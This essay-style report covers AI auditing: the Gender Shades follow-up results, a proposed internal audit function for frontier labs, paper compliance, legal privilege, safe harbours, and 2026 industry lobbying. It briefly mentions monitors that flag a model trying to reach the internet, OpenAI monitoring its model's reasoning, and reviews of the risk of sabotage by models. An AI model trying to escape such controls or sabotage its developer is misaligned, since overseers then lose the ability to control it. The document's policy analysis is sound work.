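The best-known evidence that an audit can improve an AI product comes from an audit of software that classifies faces as male or female. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the results to the companies, then published them with the companies' names.

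In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Error on all faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
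| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. The set contained about 270 darker-skinned women, which gives Amazon's figure a margin of error of roughly 5.5 percentage points. But nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, but from a worse starting point. The named companies also knew which benchmark the researchers had used and could have focused on improving their scores on it.

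The conditions were unusually favourable because anyone could buy access to the software, the fault was easy to express as a number, and the companies could fix much of it with better training data. Microsoft went further in 2022 and began withdrawing the feature that guessed people's gender. These responses are a weak guide to what a developer would do about a finding that its safety team lacks authority.

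Later evidence is mixed. The review *AI auditing* (2024) found that only some of the audits it examined led to the accountability the auditors wanted. In the EU's platform audits, negative opinions on recommender rules disappeared between the first and second rounds, but the published opinions don't show whether platforms fixed their systems or auditors became easier to satisfy. In the Gujarat trial, factories randomly assigned to stricter audits cut their pollution. This is better evidence of cause and effect, but the trial didn't involve software, and the regulator had strong powers to punish.

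### Building internal controls

A company can also try to find problems before an outsider does. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer described new controls at the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI began monitoring the complete record of what its Astra model does, including its written reasoning, and required an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. These measures followed the Hugging Face break-in, so they are better evidence of how companies respond to incidents than to audits. The public also has only OpenAI's own account of how well they work.

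An internal audit function could check such controls. This department examines a company's risk management and reports to the board of directors. Most listed companies and banks have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the practice to the catastrophic risks of frontier AI.

Under the proposal, a chief audit executive would draw up a plan, usually for the next 12 months, and the board would approve it. The auditors would work separately from the product and safety teams, and their incentives wouldn't depend on releasing models. Someone who moved from the safety team to internal audit would have to wait before auditing controls they had helped design. The EU code already requires its signatories to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage systemic risks, and to report the results to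 the board or an equivalent body, but it doesn't require an internal audit department.

The auditors would examine the models, the systems around them and the company's decision-making, which go out of date at different speeds:

| What the auditors examine | Typical question | How quickly findings go out of date | Suggested frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the filters block dangerous answers when someone attacks them? | Fast | Quarterly or twice a year for the highest risks |
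| Surrounding systems | Would staff notice someone copying the weights? | More slowly | Yearly, with continuous automated checks where possible |
| Decision-making | Can the safety team stop a release? | Slowest | Yearly |

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so roughly three would be released between yearly audits. Because more frequent audits take staff away from safety work, they propose reserving them for areas that change quickly or have recently gone wrong. For unexpected developments, they suggest reviews of six to eight weeks, which give only limited assurance.

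Internal auditors are normally entitled to see everything they need. At a frontier developer this would include incident records, logs and sometimes the weights, and auditors could use clean rooms and time limits for the most sensitive material. If the company still refused access, the auditors would have to explain how that weakened their conclusions. Employees can do this work without taking secrets outside the company, and they can examine models the company uses internally but never releases. Outsiders may still dismiss the results because the company is auditing itself. Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent chief auditor who brings in outside specialists, although this takes more coordination.

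They name no frontier developer that has an internal audit function for catastrophic risks. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have ordinary corporate internal audit departments, but that doesn't show that the auditors examine dangerous model capabilities. Anthropic came close in 2025, when an internal team and an outside organization, METR, each reviewed its report on the risk of sabotage by its models. But the internal review covered only one report and wasn't the work of a standing department with its own yearly plan.

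The internal teams and board committees in the White House accord could change this. A team would be close to internal audit if it reported directly to the committee, but if it answered to the head of research, it would have trouble criticizing that person.

### Telling real compliance from paperwork

A company complies on paper when it creates the policies, job titles and records that an auditor expects but keeps working as before. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had a large data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and incident-response procedures, but its staff hadn't patched a known weakness, which the attackers used. Audits of Boeing's 737 MAX production found that workers were not following documented procedures.

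Suppose an auditor finds that nobody at Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, reads the alarms that go off when a model tries to reach the internet. Larkfield writes an alarm policy, appoints a manager and trains 40 people. A year later, the auditor could confirm all this from documents and still not know whether anyone reads the alarms.

The auditor would learn more by setting off an alarm at night without warning and timing the response. The auditor could also look at the last 400 alarms. If staff closed every one within ten seconds, they probably weren't investigating them. If some alarms led staff to stop a training run, the control has affected a costly decision. A control that has never stopped anything may still be useful, because there may have been nothing to stop, so the auditor also needs the surprise test.

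An auditor should test a repaired product the same way, using cases the company hasn't seen, and test it again some months later. Meta removed scam ads that regulators were likely to find, which shows why repeating the old searches isn't enough.

Pressure from regulators also seems to matter. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied American industrial plants that had promised to police their own compliance with clean-air law. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or already had a poor compliance record. The findings are correlations from another industry, but they suggest that if regulators don't inspect companies under an audit law, those that most need to change will be the most likely to comply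 only on paper.

### Why lawyers prefer narrow audits

Audit findings can hurt the company that paid for them. The law firm Cooley warns clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in investigations and lawsuits. If a report states that Larkfield knew about the unread alarms in March, and a model causes damage in June, the injured party has a much stronger case. Larkfield would have been legally safer, at least in the short run, if the auditor had never asked about alarms.

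This gives a company reason to choose questions likely to have favorable answers, restrict the records an auditor sees and redact the rest. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that more companies were evaluating their models, internally and externally, but that the evaluations covered a narrow range of risks and external reviews were "far from independent". Security and cost can also justify a narrow scope. Gomez and colleagues describe a case in which METR reviewed only the methods OpenAI had used to test an open-weight model for dangerous abilities. METR could recommend improvements without access to the weights, and readers knew what it had reviewed.

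Cooley also advises developers to review the role of legal privilege in their audits. In American law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential requests for legal advice, and the advice itself, from being used as evidence. A related rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit. A company may therefore have its law firm hire the auditor, so that the findings form part of the legal advice. Privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, and it can fail. In 2020, a court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit.

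Trying to keep privilege can make a breach investigation worse. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and limited who inside the company could learn the results, so the engineers responsible for preventing another breach might never see them.

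Illinois requires developers to publish a redacted version of their mandatory audit, but a developer could first have its lawyers arrange a private practice audit. The public would benefit if the company then fixed the problems it found. If the company instead used the practice audit to learn which records to keep from the official auditor, the public would be worse off than with no practice audit.

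### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from a particular legal consequence if the company meets certain conditions. Legislators could use one to make companies less afraid of what an audit will find, but each version has a drawback.

A law could reduce penalties for companies that report their own violations. Under a policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency, a company that finds a violation through a systematic audit, discloses it within 21 days and generally corrects it within 60 can avoid the punitive part of its fine. The agency can still recover what the company gained by breaking the rule. The policy excludes violations found through audits that the law already requires, so Illinois would have to adapt it for mandatory AI audits. Even then, it might have little effect there, since the penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million and lawsuits are a greater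 risk to a large developer.

A law could instead keep audit findings out of court. American credit law does this for some tests that lenders run on themselves, such as sending matched pairs of testers to ask about loans. If a test suggests discrimination, the lender keeps the protection only if it takes corrective action. The protection doesn't cover analysis of existing loan files, so it wouldn't apply to a bank that calculated impact ratios from its decision records. Extending it would encourage more banks to do the calculation, but rejected applicants would lose some of the best evidence for their claims.

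The broadest version would protect any company that passed an audit from being sued. This would reward lenient auditors and leave people without compensation if they were harmed by a fault the auditor missed. Anthropic's framework rejects such immunity, and OpenAI's June 2026 plan seems to as well. thezvi summarizes the plan as including liability and "no blanket safe harbors" in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

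Outside researchers need protection too, because a company can suspend their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of use. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues propose that companies promise not to suspend or sue people who test models in good faith. Criminals would then claim to be researchers, so someone would have to decide who qualifies, and if the company decides, it can still exclude its critics.

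### What companies asked for in 2026

OpenAI's public position changed considerably in a year. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California's governor to avoid requirements that duplicated federal and European ones, and it lobbied against SB 53. By July 2026, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) was listing independent audits among the core elements that state laws should share. On 9 September he endorsed California's SB 813 and AB 1405, and said that OpenAI had reconsidered some bills because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. The legislature had already passed both bills and was sending them to the governor, so the endorsement came too late to affect their content.

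Six days later, OpenAI supported a federal audit requirement for the first time. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company backed "parts" of the FRONTIER Act, namely the independent audits, but not necessarily the whole bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had worked on the proposal together.

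OpenAI also wanted to limit what governments could do. In June, its chief executive opposed requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). OpenAI's plan that month would also have Congress override state laws on frontier safety, as thezvi notes. An auditor who can only report is much less likely to delay a release than an official who can refuse permission.

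Anthropic went further. In June, Amodei called for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether aircraft are safe to fly. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a law based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace of development. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) adds that he wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps develop the next one, and suggests that the government should be able to block training or releases.

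### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees. Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI use the term when leading companies help write rules that suit themselves. David Sacks, President Trump's former "AI czar", made this charge against Amodei's November plan, AIAIAI.FYI reports. Sacks had argued in September that product liability should discipline AI companies and that they should slow down without asking for anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). On the left, Noah wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, 2026).

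Liability has an advantage over an approval system because it doesn't require officials to know in advance which models are dangerous. But it takes effect after the harm, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Liability alone also gives companies more reason not to look for faults, since a written finding helps whoever sues them. Audits and liability therefore work better together than Sacks suggests by presenting them as a choice.

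Both companies have answered the charge of regulatory capture. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has faced this accusation for advocating regulation, but says that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. His November essay argues that a company can also start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. His evidence is mostly Anthropic's own experience of recruiting. Lehane argues that frontier laboratories already largely set their own rules, so public standards and independent verification would reduce their power.

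These reasons are compatible with self-interest. A company that spends heavily on safety benefits if its rivals must do the same, and the public may benefit too. The details of a proposal are therefore more informative than its author's motives. A wait between models would first constrain the company with the strongest model, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to hurt smaller rivals. A federal law that overrode stricter state laws, or let developers choose their own auditors, would help developers whatever their reasons for supporting it. Noah's concern about who designs the rules applies most strongly to such provisions.

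The cost to smaller developers depends largely on whom a law covers. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during development, along with stronger cybersecurity. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, said such rules could create a "moat" around established companies if they eventually applied to more developers, but that the protections might be needed anyway. When OpenAI opposed state rules in 2025, it similarly wrote that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

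Brundage and colleagues estimate that their most basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The higher figure is 0.12% of annual revenue for a developer at Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold, while the lower figure would be 6% for a start-up with $5 million in revenue. The auditor's fee is only part of the expense. OpenAI said its new safeguards had required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

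Lehane wants federal requirements to apply only to the few well-resourced frontier laboratories. A revenue threshold does this reasonably well at first, but a developer that has just crossed it pays about as much for a basic audit as one with a hundred times the revenue. Smaller companies may also face audits that no law requires if business customers begin asking every supplier for a report.
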